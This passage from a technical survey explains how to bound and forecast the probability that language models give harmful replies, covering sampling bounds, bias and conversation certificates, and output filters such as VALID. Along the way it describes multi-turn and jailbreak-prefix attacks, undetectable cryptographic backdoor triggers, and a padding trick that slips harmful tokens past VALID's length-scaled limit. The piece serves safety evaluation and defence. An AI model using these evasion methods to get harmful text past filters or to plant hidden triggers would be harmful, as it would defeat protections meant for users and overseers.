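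A tester can allow for the difference between the two systems if the shift in each token's probability has a known limit. If no token's probability differs by more than a factor of 1.01, the probability of an N-token reply differs by at most a factor of 1.01ᴺ. The tester divides the lower bound by this factor and multiplies the upper bound by it. A bound of one in a million would hardly change for short replies, since the factor is 1.17 for 16 tokens and 1.4 for 32, but the factor grows to 145 for 500 tokens.

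The limit is hard to prove. In Yuan and colleagues' near-tie, the probability of "know" changed by a factor of 1.07, and 32 shifts of that size in the same direction would change a reply's probability about eightfold. Typical shifts are probably much smaller, because the same rounding step changes a probability of 0.99 by only about 0.1 percent. Errors in opposite directions also partly cancel. But neither fact proves a maximum, so a bound adjusted in this way is only as reliable as the assumed limit.

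Lower temperatures magnify the effect of rounding error, because the software divides each score, including its error, by the temperature T. A difference of 0.125 between two scores gives a probability ratio of 1.13 at temperature 1, 1.87 at temperature 0.2 and 12 at temperature 0.05. At temperature zero (greedy decoding), any difference decides the choice. A small numerical change therefore shifts the harm probability only slightly at temperature 1, but can shift it from 0 to 1 under greedy decoding.

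A greedy result can still be useful on other systems if the tester records the gap between the two highest scores at every token. If every gap is larger than any plausible rounding difference, another system should produce the same reply. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) traces changed replies to tokens whose top two scores are close. Where a gap is too small, the tester can follow both tokens and judge all the resulting replies. Ten near-ties along each path would give 1,024 replies, far fewer than the millions of samples a comparable confidence bound would need.

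## How do results for one prompt extend to many prompts?

A harm probability applies to one exact prompt, but people can ask for the same thing in many ways. To measure how much the wording matters, Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 non-adversarial rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, and estimated the harm probability of every version with reweighted sampling. The table shows two requests, with the most harmful of the 25 rewordings for each model.

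| Topic of the request | Model | Original wording | Most harmful rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading xenophobia | Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.19 |
| Spreading xenophobia | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.28 |
| Spreading xenophobia | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.45 |
| Belittling someone over gender | Phi-4 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹² | 0.0015 |
| Belittling someone over gender | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0014 |
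| Belittling someone over gender | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 0.14 |

For Phi-4, changing a few words of the first request raised the estimate about 200,000-fold. The table shows the worst of 25 rewordings, so a typical one makes less difference. The tiny estimates for the original wordings may also be too low, because reweighted sampling can miss some kinds of harmful reply. The high estimates are more reliable, because plain sampling of replies to the most harmful rewordings gave similar results.

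A single bad wording can dominate the average. If users were equally likely to choose any of the 26 versions of the first request, Phi-4's average harm probability would be at least 0.19 / 26 = 0.0073, even if the other 25 versions were perfectly safe. That is nearly 8,000 times the probability for the original wording.

### Four ways to measure risk over many prompts

A claim about many prompts must specify the prompt distribution and the quantity being measured. For example, 999 of every 1,000 prompts might have a harm probability of one in a million, while the other one has a harm probability of 0.5.

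| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Average harm probability | 0.0005 |
| Share of prompts with a harm probability above 10 percent | 0.001 |
| Chance that 1,000 random prompts include a dangerous one | 63% |
| Chance of any harmful reply to 1,000 random prompts, with one reply each | 39% |

A tester who studied one typical prompt would probably find a harm probability of one in a million, 500 times lower than the average across prompts.

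The average harm probability is the easiest of these to bound. If the tester draws a new random prompt each time and samples one reply to it, every reply has the same chance of being harmful, which is the average harm probability, so the Clopper-Pearson method works exactly as it does for one prompt. If 3 million random prompts yield 3 million harmless replies, the average is below one in a million with 95 percent confidence, however many prompts are possible.

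Drawing several replies to each prompt is less informative than drawing the same total number of replies with a new prompt for each. Suppose a tester draws 100 prompts, samples 100 replies to each, and finds all 10,000 replies harmless. The average probability of harm across prompts could still be far above 0.03 percent, the bound that 10,000 independent prompts with one harmless reply each would give. If one prompt in 200 always led to harm and the rest never did, the average would be 0.5 percent, but 61 percent of such tests would include none of the harmful prompts. The valid bound is about 3 percent, because the test contains only 100 independent prompts.

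For an estimate of the average from m prompts with r replies each,

variance = V / m + W / (m × r)

where V is the variance of the harm probability between prompts and W is the average of p(1 − p) over prompts. Extra replies to the same prompts reduce only the second term. For a fixed total number of replies, one reply per prompt therefore gives the most precise average. Repeated replies are useful for other purposes, such as finding the share of prompts with a harm probability above 10 percent, since one reply reveals little about its prompt.

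### Certificates for random prefixes

*Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced LLMCert-B, a method that bounds how often a model's replies are free of bias. It starts with versions of an incomplete sentence that differ only in a person's gender or race. Each test puts the same random prefix before every version, has the model complete them, and checks whether the replies treat the groups differently. After 50 tests, each with a new prefix, the Clopper-Pearson method gives a 95 percent confidence interval for the probability of unbiased replies.

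The prefixes came from three distributions:

- random tokens
- a known jailbreak mixed with instructions from other jailbreaks, with some tokens changed at random
- a known jailbreak with random noise added to its embeddings, the numbers that represent its tokens inside the model

The table gives results for 250 sentences about people's professions. The last two columns show the average lower and upper ends of the 250 intervals.

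| Model | Unbiased, no prefix | Unbiased, unmodified jailbreak | Random tokens | Mixed jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 100.0% | 41.0% | 0.92 to 1.00 | 0.22 to 0.42 |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 50.2% | 0.92 to 1.00 | 0.44 to 0.67 |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 0.92 to 1.00 | 0.80 to 0.96 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 99.8% | 0.93 to 1.00 | 0.92 to 1.00 |

GPT-4 almost always resisted the unmodified jailbreak but was less reliable against random variations of it, which a test with one fixed jailbreak would not have shown.

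Each certificate covers one sentence and one way of drawing prefixes. Mistral-7B looks nearly free of bias with random-token prefixes and mostly biased with mixed-jailbreak prefixes, so quoting either interval without its prefix distribution would be misleading. Chaudhary and colleagues note that their certificates describe average behaviour rather than the worst case.

Fifty tests can't show that bias is rare, because even if all 50 results are unbiased, the interval for the probability of an unbiased result runs from 0.929 to 1, so the probability of bias could be as high as 7 percent. The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet are about as good as this test can give. The intervals also don't account for errors by the automated judge for these sentences, which agreed with people in only 76 percent of cases.

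### Certificates for conversations

Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, extended the approach to conversations, where a user can work towards a harmful goal through questions that look innocent. For each goal, the researchers had language models write related but less harmful questions, and kept 100. They then linked pairs of questions whose meanings were similar but not nearly identical. A set of 100 allows about 9 billion sequences of five different questions, so testing them all is impractical.

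The researchers used several methods to draw conversations. One picks questions at random and adds a jailbreak to each with a probability of 20 percent. Another follows links between related questions, and in some tests the final question is close to the harmful goal. A third tends to move closer to the goal after the model answers and further away after it refuses.

A conversation counts as harmful if GPT-4o judges that at least one reply reveals the information sought. The team drew 50 conversations for each combination of goal and distribution. The table shows the median lower and upper bounds across 40 cybercrime goals.

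| Model | Random questions with jailbreaks | Related questions ending near the goal |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.721 to 0.935 | 0.543 to 0.813 |
| Mistral Large | 0.652 to 0.892 | 0.533 to 0.805 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.028 to 0.205 | 0.195 to 0.467 |
| Nova Premier | 0.000 to 0.071 | 0.001 to 0.106 |

The hardest distribution varied by model. Random questions with jailbreaks were more effective against DeepSeek-R1, while related questions were more effective against Claude Sonnet 4. Nova Premier's interval of 0.000 to 0.071 is the result of observing 50 conversations, all harmless, so the true probability of a harmful conversation could be 7 percent or one in a million.

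Wang and colleagues also compared their lower bounds with the share of harmful results in fixed tests. For DeepSeek-R1 and cybercrime, the lower bound exceeded the rate for single questions by more than 0.05 in 157 of 160 combinations of goal and distribution, but exceeded the rate for fixed five-question conversations by that much in only 22. The comparison with single questions is uneven because a conversation gives the model several chances to produce a harmful reply. If each of five replies independently had a 10 percent chance of being harmful, 41 percent of conversations would contain harm.

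### Running BEAVER on random prefixes

Wadhwa and colleagues combined both kinds of guarantee in an earlier version of their paper. They drew 50 random adversarial prefixes for one privacy prompt and ran BEAVER, their search program, on the prompt with each prefix. For Llama-3.2-3B, BEAVER proved that the harm probability was above 10 percent with 29 of the 50 prefixes. This gives a 95 percent interval of 0.432 to 0.718 for the proportion of all such prefixes for which BEAVER would prove the same. For Qwen3-4B, the count was 21 and the interval was 0.282 to 0.568.

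These intervals look like the ones for conversations but measure something else:

| Test | Drawn at random | What the interval covers |
|---|---|---|
| LLMCert-B | prefixes | probability that the replies to one set of prompts are unbiased |
| Conversation certificate | conversations | probability that at least one reply reveals the harmful information |
| BEAVER on prefixes | prefixes | share of prefixes for which BEAVER proves a harm probability above 10% |

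BEAVER's proofs are sound, so the lower end of its interval also applies to the model itself. With 95 percent confidence, at least 43.2 percent of prefixes lead to a harm probability above 10 percent, so the average harm probability over all prefixes is at least 0.432 × 0.1 = 0.043. The true share of risky prefixes could exceed the interval's upper end of 71.8 percent, because prefixes that BEAVER could not settle may also be risky.

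Wadhwa and colleagues add that if the distribution contained 10 billion prefixes, 4.3 billion of them would be risky. Wang and colleagues similarly convert their intervals into numbers of conversations. These conversions are valid only if every prefix or conversation is equally likely, because otherwise a few common ones could account for most of the probability.

Sound bounds on individual prompts do not reduce the number of prompts needed for a safety claim. Suppose BEAVER proved that the probability of harm was below one in a million for each of the 50 prefixes. At 95 percent confidence, up to 5.8 percent of the remaining prefixes could still be dangerous, so the upper bound on the average probability of harm would be about 0.058. Lowering that bound to roughly one in a million would take about 3 million prefixes. With that many, sampling one random reply to each and finding them all harmless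 would give nearly the same bound without any search.

Another option is to predict, for each new prompt, a minimum number of replies before the first unsafe one, as Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2026) do in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*. Their guarantee is about how often such predictions are correct across prompts, so the prediction for any particular prompt can still be wrong.

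### Estimating outputs that never appear in the sample

Plain sampling gives an estimate of zero when none of the sampled prompts leads to the event. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied ways to get a better estimate with the same amount of computation. They used transformers with only one, two or four layers.

The task was to estimate how often a model's most probable next token would be a certain target token, which is a much simpler event than a harmful reply. A program drew each input token independently from a stated distribution, such as random English words or pieces of Python code. Because the model used greedy decoding, all the randomness came from the input.

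Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs to determine the true probabilities, then chose target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs. Even an event with a probability of 10⁻⁵ has a 52 percent chance of never appearing in a plain sample of that size.

Two of the methods use importance sampling, altering the distribution of inputs rather than the model. The first samples input tokens more often if they tend to raise the target token's score. It treats each position separately, so it can miss combinations, such as two matching words that matter only together. The second takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs that give the target a high score.

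The other two methods extrapolate from the model's activations. For each ordinary input, the simpler one measures the gap between the highest score and the target's score, then uses a bell curve to estimate how often that gap would close. The second, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits the activations just before the output into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs.

For example, suppose the model outputs the target token only when both parts are unusually large. Each part is large for one input in 1,000, independently of the other, so both are large for one input in a million. In a sample of 65,536 inputs, each part is large about 66 times, but there is a 94 percent chance that no input has both parts large. Pairing every first part with every second part gives about 4.3 billion artificial combinations, and both parts are large in about one in a million of these. The method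 can therefore estimate the target token's probability even if no sampled input produces it.

The calculation assumes that the two parts are independent. The method makes them uncorrelated, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other, especially at extreme values. If the two large values occurred together for one input in 100,000, the estimate in the example would be ten times too low. There would be a 52 percent chance that the sample contained no such input, in which case the error would go unnoticed.

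In these experiments, importance sampling was generally more accurate than activation extrapolation, and both outperformed plain sampling. Wu and Hilton still see a reason to develop extrapolation, because a method that works from activations could in principle detect a risk even when the inputs that cause the event are very hard to find. Importance sampling has to find those inputs, so in that case it probably returns zero.

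### How the scoring changes the winner

Ranking these methods requires a decision about how bad each kind of error is. For a true probability p and an estimate x, Wu and Hilton used the penalty

p/x − ln(p/x) − 1

An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, while one ten times too high gets 1.4. This suits safety work, where missing a danger is usually worse than a false alarm. But the penalty is infinite for an estimate of zero, which some methods often return. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in a real test.

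Parulekar and Liu replaced this with a penalty that stays finite at zero:

penalty = ∫ (t − p) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = p to t = x

The small constant ε prevents the infinite value, and α sets the balance between the two kinds of error. With α = 2 and ε = 0, the formula gives Wu and Hilton's penalty. With α = 1.5 and a negligible ε, an estimate ten times too low gets the same penalty as one ten times too high.

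They also developed a new estimator for the same small models. It fits a distribution to the activations and then moves towards the rare event through a chain of less rare ones, as the splitting methods do for single prompts. It drops the earlier assumption that two parts of the activations are independent, but its accuracy depends on how well the fitted distribution matches the real one.

When overestimates and underestimates were penalized roughly equally, the new estimator beat the strongest earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, Quadratic Logit Decomposition could win because it tends to overestimate. That tendency is useful in a safety test, but the estimates aren't upper bounds, because any particular one can still be too low.

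### Forecasting the worst prompt in a large deployment

Jones and colleagues use a small test to predict how dangerous the worst prompt in a much larger deployment will be. They measure a harm probability p for each test prompt and convert it to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima, suggests that the highest scores often follow a simple pattern:

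ln(share of prompts with a score above ψ) ≈ a × ψ + b

Here a is negative, because higher scores are rarer. The method fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting the share to 1/n gives the score that one prompt in n exceeds, and reversing the conversion gives its harm probability:

Q(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

forecast = e^(−e^(−Q(n)))

(The paper prints the formula for Q(n) with a minus sign before b, which does not follow from the previous step.)

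Each time n grows tenfold, the logarithm of the harm probability shrinks towards zero by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has a harm probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a harm probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has gone from −6 to −4, which is two-thirds of its earlier size. The forecast for one prompt in 10,000 multiplies the exponent by two-thirds again, which gives a harm probability above about 0.002.

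| Number of prompts, n | Harm probability that one prompt in n exceeds | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001 | test |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | test |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 0.017 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 0.065 | forecast |

Small errors in the test can become larger errors in the forecast. If the second measurement were 10⁻⁴·⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, about a third as large, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be about a sixth as large.

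Even a perfect forecast of the level that one prompt in n exceeds would not be an upper bound, because the worst of n random prompts has a 63 percent chance of exceeding that level. A developer who wants to be 95 percent sure that all n prompts stay below a level needs one that only about one prompt in 20n exceeds.

### How accurate are the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. In most experiments, p was the probability that a request would produce one fixed harmful text.

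The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 percent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been large. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 250. Its forecasts were too low 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the extreme-value method.

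The researchers also forecast the probability that a whole deployment, with one reply to each request, will produce at least one harmful reply. This probability can be high even if no individual request is especially dangerous, because many small risks add up. With tests of 1,000 requests, the forecasts had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers measured harm more realistically by drawing 100 or 500 replies to each request and counting those that contained an important keyword. The average forecast error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. The forecasts were right in 75 percent of cases about whether the worst request would have a harm probability above 0.5. These probabilities were much higher than those of exact texts, which probably made them easier to forecast.

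Angell and colleagues applied the same idea to their rewordings, using estimates of the total harm probability instead of the probability of a fixed text. If F is the share of prompts with a harm probability at or below some level, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds it is

1 − Fⁿ

For example, if 1 percent of prompts exceed the level, 500 new prompts have a 99.3 percent chance of including at least one that does. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30 percent of their 7,725 rewordings and accurately predicted the worst cases among the rest. But they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request had versions in both groups. Predicting the risk of entirely new requests would be harder.

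None of these forecasts can guarantee safety. The pattern in the ten highest scores may not continue, especially if a different kind of prompt causes the worst failures. If one prompt in 50,000 contains a phrase that disables a model's refusals, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 98 percent chance of missing it, and the phrase's effect may not show up in the other scores. Jones and colleagues also assume that the test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and they checked their forecasts only for deployments up to about 1,000 times as large as the test.

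### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues replay real ChatGPT conversations instead of inventing a prompt distribution. They pick user messages at random, keep the conversation up to and including each one, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then checks these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

They tested the method on several GPT-5 releases. They fixed the forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results, but made those for earlier models retrospectively. Across the releases, there were 13 comparable cases in which the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them, and OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts did so in 7. Those prompts come from conversations in which earlier models misbehaved, so they are useful for finding weaknesses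 but do not represent ordinary use.

For GPT-5.4, the simulation did less well against a simple forecast that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but not on average. Where rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, it was more accurate in 8 of 11 cases. It would therefore help a developer mainly when a new model behaves differently from the old one, which is also when a forecast matters most.

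The new model responds to conversations that users had with an older model, and those users might have written different later messages to the new one. To measure the effect, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations. Using older conversations caused errors of at most about 2.5-fold, much smaller than the largest errors from differences between the simulated and real environments.

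Sample size still limits a forecast that uses real prompts. Suppose a forecast used 325,000 conversations, a quarter of the study's total. A behaviour that occurs 10 times per 100,000 replies would appear about 33 times, giving a standard error of about 18 percent of the true rate. A behaviour that occurs once in 200,000 replies, the limit OpenAI gives for the method, would appear 1.6 times on average, and 20 percent of such samples would contain no cases.

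The prompts also cover only part of ChatGPT's use. The main experiments left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who had opted out of sharing their data. A forecast from this sample may be wrong for a company that uses the same model through its own software.

### Rare events under an artificial prompt distribution

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, take the opposite approach. Their program, RareTrap, draws prompts from an artificial distribution designed to make rare events easier to reach. It works as follows:

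1. The program draws a short list of random numbers from a bell curve.
2. A fixed formula turns the list into a series of points in the embedding space of a second model, called the surrogate.
3. The program replaces each point with the nearest token, and the tokens together form the prompt.
4. The tested model answers with greedy decoding, and the program scores how severe the behaviour is.

The program keeps the prompts with the most severe results, makes small changes to their underlying numbers, and repeats the process with a higher threshold. As in other splitting methods, it estimates the probability of the final event by multiplying together the shares of prompts that pass each threshold.

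This method needs only the tested model's replies, so it works on models available only through a chat window. Eshra and colleagues tested ten open models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They looked for replies that were far too long and, in the open models, for endless repetition. They report estimates from as few as 200 prompts. With plain sampling, finding no such reply in 200 prompts would show only that its probability is below about 1.5 percent.

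The method needs behaviours that have a natural scale, as both of these do. For example, a reply of 2,000 tokens is a step towards one of 10,000. Many kinds of harm have no such intermediate steps, so the program would have nothing to guide it.

The artificial distribution also limits what the results mean. Eshra and colleagues warn that their probabilities are reference values for comparing models, not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use. A different surrogate distribution produces different prompts and can change the estimated risk, so a probability of 0.003 under one surrogate does not mean that three in 1,000 real conversations will show the behaviour. The probability can still help a developer compare two models if both are given the same prompts.

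### When the mix of prompts changes

If the prompt distribution changes but no prompt becomes more than M times as common, the average harm probability is at most M times the old upper bound. For example, if each jailbreak prompt becomes ten times as common and no other prompt's frequency increases by a larger factor, a bound of one in a million rises to ten in a million.

This correction fails when someone chooses a dangerous prompt on purpose. If an attacker sends only a prompt that had a one-in-a-trillion chance of appearing in the test distribution, M is a trillion and the bound is useless. Protecting against that attacker requires a bound that holds for every possible prompt.

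## Can a bound hold for every possible prompt?

With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10¹⁰³ possible prompts of 20 tokens, and an attacker can choose any of them. Tree search would have to start again for each one, and sampling random prompts bounds only an average over prompts. An ordinary chatbot may have no useful bound, because some prompt, such as a request to repeat a given text, may produce the harmful reply nearly every time. In *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) say they know of only vacuous guarantees for general models, such as the guarantee that a reply's probability is at most 1.

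A developer who wants a useful bound for every prompt therefore has to change the system. One way is to add a second model and release a reply only if its probability under the main model is not too far above its probability under the second.

### Triggers that testing cannot find

Testing more prompts cannot replace such a bound, because someone with access to a model's training can hide a trigger in it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows how to do this with digital signatures. A signature is a string that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can feasibly produce. The altered model behaves normally unless its input contains a valid signature, and then it does what the attacker wants. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to find the trigger by trying inputs.

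For some training methods, the paper also describes a trigger that a tester can't detect even with the weights and the training data. An attacker can plant it by tampering only with the random numbers used in training. These results concern classifiers and rely on standard cryptographic assumptions.

Not every trigger can be hidden this well. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies triggers that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned training examples. If training can teach the model to recognise the trigger, a defender can repeat that training and learn to recognise it too. The defender needs no more labelled examples than the attacker used, but must first obtain examples of the trigger, which access to the weights doesn't provide. The result doesn't cover triggers that an attacker writes directly into the weights or plants through the random numbers.

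### A second model that doesn't read the prompt

Emde and colleagues' method, VALID, is for assistants that should stay on one topic, such as medicine. It combines a capable main model, L, with a small guide model, G, that has learned only from permitted text. The system handles a prompt x as follows:

1. The main model draws a reply y.
2. The system computes L(y | x), the reply's probability under the main model, and G(y), its probability under the guide without the prompt.
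3. If L(y | x) is at most 2^(k × N) × G(y), the system releases the reply. N is the reply's length in tokens, and the developer chooses k.
4. Otherwise the system tries again. After T failed rounds, it declines to answer.

With k = 2, a reply passes if the main model gives it at most four times the guide's probability per token, on average.

In any one round, the chance that the system draws y and releases it is L(y | x) if y passes the test, and zero if it doesn't. A reply that passes has L(y | x) ≤ 2^(k × N) × G(y), so the chance can't exceed that limit in either case. Adding up at most T rounds gives

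P(system releases y | x) ≤ T × 2^(k × N) × G(y)

Emde and colleagues prove this bound. The prompt does not appear on the right-hand side because the guide never receives it as input. An attacker can still use the prompt to make the main model more likely to write y, but once L(y | x) exceeds the limit, the system rejects y. The proof assumes nothing about how the main model behaves, so the bound holds even if that model contains an undetectable trigger.

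The table works through an example with 20-token replies, k = 2 and T = 1, using per-token probabilities from the paper.

| | On-topic reply | Off-topic reply |
|---|---|---|
| Main model, per token | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Guide model, per token | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Ratio per token | 2 | 10 |
| Decision | release | reject |
| Upper bound for any prompt | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻²⁸ |

Asking the system to repeat the off-topic text would push the ratio towards 100, so the system would still reject it. The text can pass only if the prompt lowers the text's probability under the main model to 0.04 per token or less, and then it would appear at most about once in 10²⁸ replies.

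The same rule can reject good answers. If a question makes its answer obvious, the main model might give each token of the answer a probability of 0.9, while the guide, which isn't given the question, gives it 0.05. The ratio is 18 per token, so the system rejects a correct, on-topic reply.

### How tight are the bounds, and what do they cost?

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on three topics:

| Permitted topic | Main model | Guide model | Off-topic test texts |
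|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare's plays | Gemma 2 2B | 34 million parameters | film reviews, an old Bible and other texts |
| Computer science news | Gemma 2 2B | 109 million parameters | the same texts, plus news on other subjects |
| Medical questions | Llama 3 8B | 184 million parameters | answers to non-medical questions |

With k set so that the system refused 10 percent of on-topic texts, the upper bound was below 10⁻¹⁰ for 95 percent of the off-topic texts in each test. Any long text is improbable under an ordinary prompt, so the small number is less impressive than it sounds. But the bound also covers prompts designed to force the text out, so an attacker can't make the system reliably recite it.

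Emde and colleagues use the highest bound among all the off-topic test texts as their overall figure. On the medical task, lowering this figure to 10⁻⁵ meant refusing about 15 percent of on-topic texts. The figure covers every prompt but only the off-topic texts in the test set, so a text outside that set could have a higher bound.

Tighter bounds also lowered scores on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions. A question counted as correct only if the main model chose the right answer and the system accepted a written version of it. The score fell from 73.4 percent without VALID to 66.7 percent with a bound of 10⁻⁵ and 47.7 percent with a bound of 10⁻¹⁰. On medical questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, the score was 37.1 percent with a bound of 1, which guarantees nothing, and 14.1 percent with a bound of 10⁻¹⁰. The guide was trained on PubMedQA, and MMLU's questions are different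 enough that the system often rejected answers to them.

More rounds reduce these refusals. Raising T from 1 to 5 roughly halved them for k above 2 and made the bound only five times higher. The guide is small, so it adds little computation, but the system can't show users a reply until it has scored the whole text.

The guide separated the test texts well. At the best threshold for the medical task, the system rejected 99 percent of off-topic texts and only 1 percent of on-topic ones. Replies that the main model wrote itself were harder to separate. Emde and colleagues report how far the bound lies below the main model's own probability for each off-topic reply. With one round, a bound above that probability means that the reply passes, so their percentiles also show roughly how many replies pass:

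| On-topic replies refused | Off-topic replies released |
|---|---|
| 1% | more than half |
| 10% | at least a tenth |
| 20% | less than a tenth |

These replies answered ordinary off-topic questions, without any attack. The system can therefore release off-topic replies often even if the bound on each exact text is tiny.

### From one reply to all harmful replies

To limit the harm probability, a developer would have to add up the bounds on all harmful replies. Emde and colleagues call this sum intractable, because the harmful set is enormous and hard to define. Even where it is possible to calculate, the total can be useless. Suppose the off-topic replies in the 20-token example can use any of several words at each position, and the guide gives each word a probability of 0.01:

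| Choices per token | Number of off-topic replies | Upper bound on their total probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.1 × 10⁻²⁸ |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 20 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 0.012 |
| 25 | 9.1 × 10²⁷ | 1 |

With 25 choices per token, the bound on each reply is still 1.1 × 10⁻²⁸, but the bound on the total says nothing.

Emde and colleagues suggest that a bound of about 10⁻⁹ could limit a service with 10 requests per second to about one off-topic reply a year. This estimate is right for a single off-topic text, but if 1,000 such texts each had a probability of 10⁻⁹, the service would produce about 300 of them a year.

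The limit in step 3 also grows with the length of the reply, so an attacker could get harmful text past it by adding padding. Suppose a prompt produces 90 tokens of ordinary medical text with a ratio of 2 per token, followed by 10 harmful tokens with a ratio of 1,000 each. The ratio for the whole reply is about 2¹⁹⁰. With k = 2, the limit for 100 tokens is 2²⁰⁰, so the reply passes, although the harmful part would fail on its own. The bound on the probability of this exact reply is very small because the padding could take so many forms, but the attacker cares only about the last ten tokens. Emde and colleagues discuss a similar attack, in which the main model copies text to which the guide assigns high probability. They expect it to be difficult because the attacker can't see the guide's probabilities.

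### Bounding whole events

VALID adapts a method from copyright research that avoids this problem by limiting the ratio for the whole reply. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, compare a model p with a safe model that learned without access to a particular copyrighted work. They call p k-near access-free if, for every such work, prompt and reply,

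p(y | x) ≤ 2ᵏ × safe(y | x)

Here k is a fixed number of bits for the whole reply, however long it is. Adding up both sides over all the replies in any set E gives

p(E | x) ≤ 2ᵏ × safe(E | x)

The set can contain every near-copy of a novel's first page without anyone having to list them. If the safe model produces one of them with probability 10⁻³⁰ and k is 10, the main model produces one with probability at most about 10⁻²⁷.

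One way to build such a model is to split the training data in half and train a model on each half. If a work appears in only one half, the model trained on the other half is safe for that work. Vyas and colleagues then give each reply the lower of its two probabilities and rescale the results so they sum to one. Suppose each model reproduces a different novel half the time, and the two models otherwise behave identically. The combined model never reproduces either novel, because each novel has a probability of zero under one of the models.

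In a test with two 350-million-parameter language models, the guaranteed ratio averaged 0.228 bits per token, while the average uncertainty about the next token was 3.2 bits. If those averages held over a 100-token passage, the combined model could be at most about 7 million times as likely as the safe model to copy it. The safe model would write that exact passage by chance with a probability of around 10⁻⁹⁷, so the bound on the combined model's probability would still be tiny.

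However, the safe model also receives the prompt. If a user asks for a text that the prompt contains, the safe model will probably print it, and the bound then allows the main model to print it too. Vyas and colleagues consider this reasonable for copyright, since the user supplied the text, but it would be a serious gap in protection against harmful replies.

Their sampler, which VALID adapts, also keeps drawing replies until one passes. Redrawing divides the bound's safe probability by the chance that a reply passes, and a hostile prompt could make that chance extremely small. VALID avoids this problem by giving up after T rounds.

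A developer could combine the two approaches, with a guide that doesn't read the prompt, at most T rounds and a fixed limit B on the ratio for the whole reply. The same derivation then gives

P(system releases a reply in E | x) ≤ T × B × G(E)

Padding no longer helps an attacker, because E can include every reply that contains the harmful passage. The tester also needs to study only the guide's distribution to cover every prompt. If 3 million samples from the guide are all harmless, G(E) is below one in a million with 95 percent confidence. With B = 1,000 and T = 1, the harm probability is then below one in 1,000 for every prompt, provided the judge can recognise harm from the reply alone.

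The fixed limit makes long replies difficult. If the main model typically gives each token of on-topic text twice the probability the guide does, the ratio passes 1,000 at the tenth token, and the system refuses nearly everything longer. So Emde and colleagues let the limit grow with length. But with k = 2 and 20-token replies, their limit is about 10¹², and a bound of one in a million on all harmful replies would take about 3 × 10¹⁸ harmless samples from the guide.

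### Later methods from copyright and security

Newer systems apply the comparison while the model generates text. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) mixes the token probabilities of a capable model with those of a safe model trained only on openly licensed text. A fixed budget limits how far the mixture can differ from the safe model, and any budget unused at one token carries over to later tokens. With Llama 3.1 70B and a safe model of 1.8 billion parameters, generation was about 1.1 times slower. At settings that closed at least 75 percent of the gap in copying between the two models, the system's best score for factual accuracy was 0.53, compared with 0.09 for the safe model alone.

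The main version of this method limits the average log ratio, not the maximum, which gives a much weaker guarantee for rare events. Suppose the safe model produces a harmful reply with probability 10⁻¹² and the total budget is one bit. A limit on the maximum keeps the probability below 2 × 10⁻¹², but a limit on the average lets it rise to nearly 3 percent. He and colleagues also offer a version that limits the maximum. It produced more fluent text for the same amount of copying, but was less accurate on facts.

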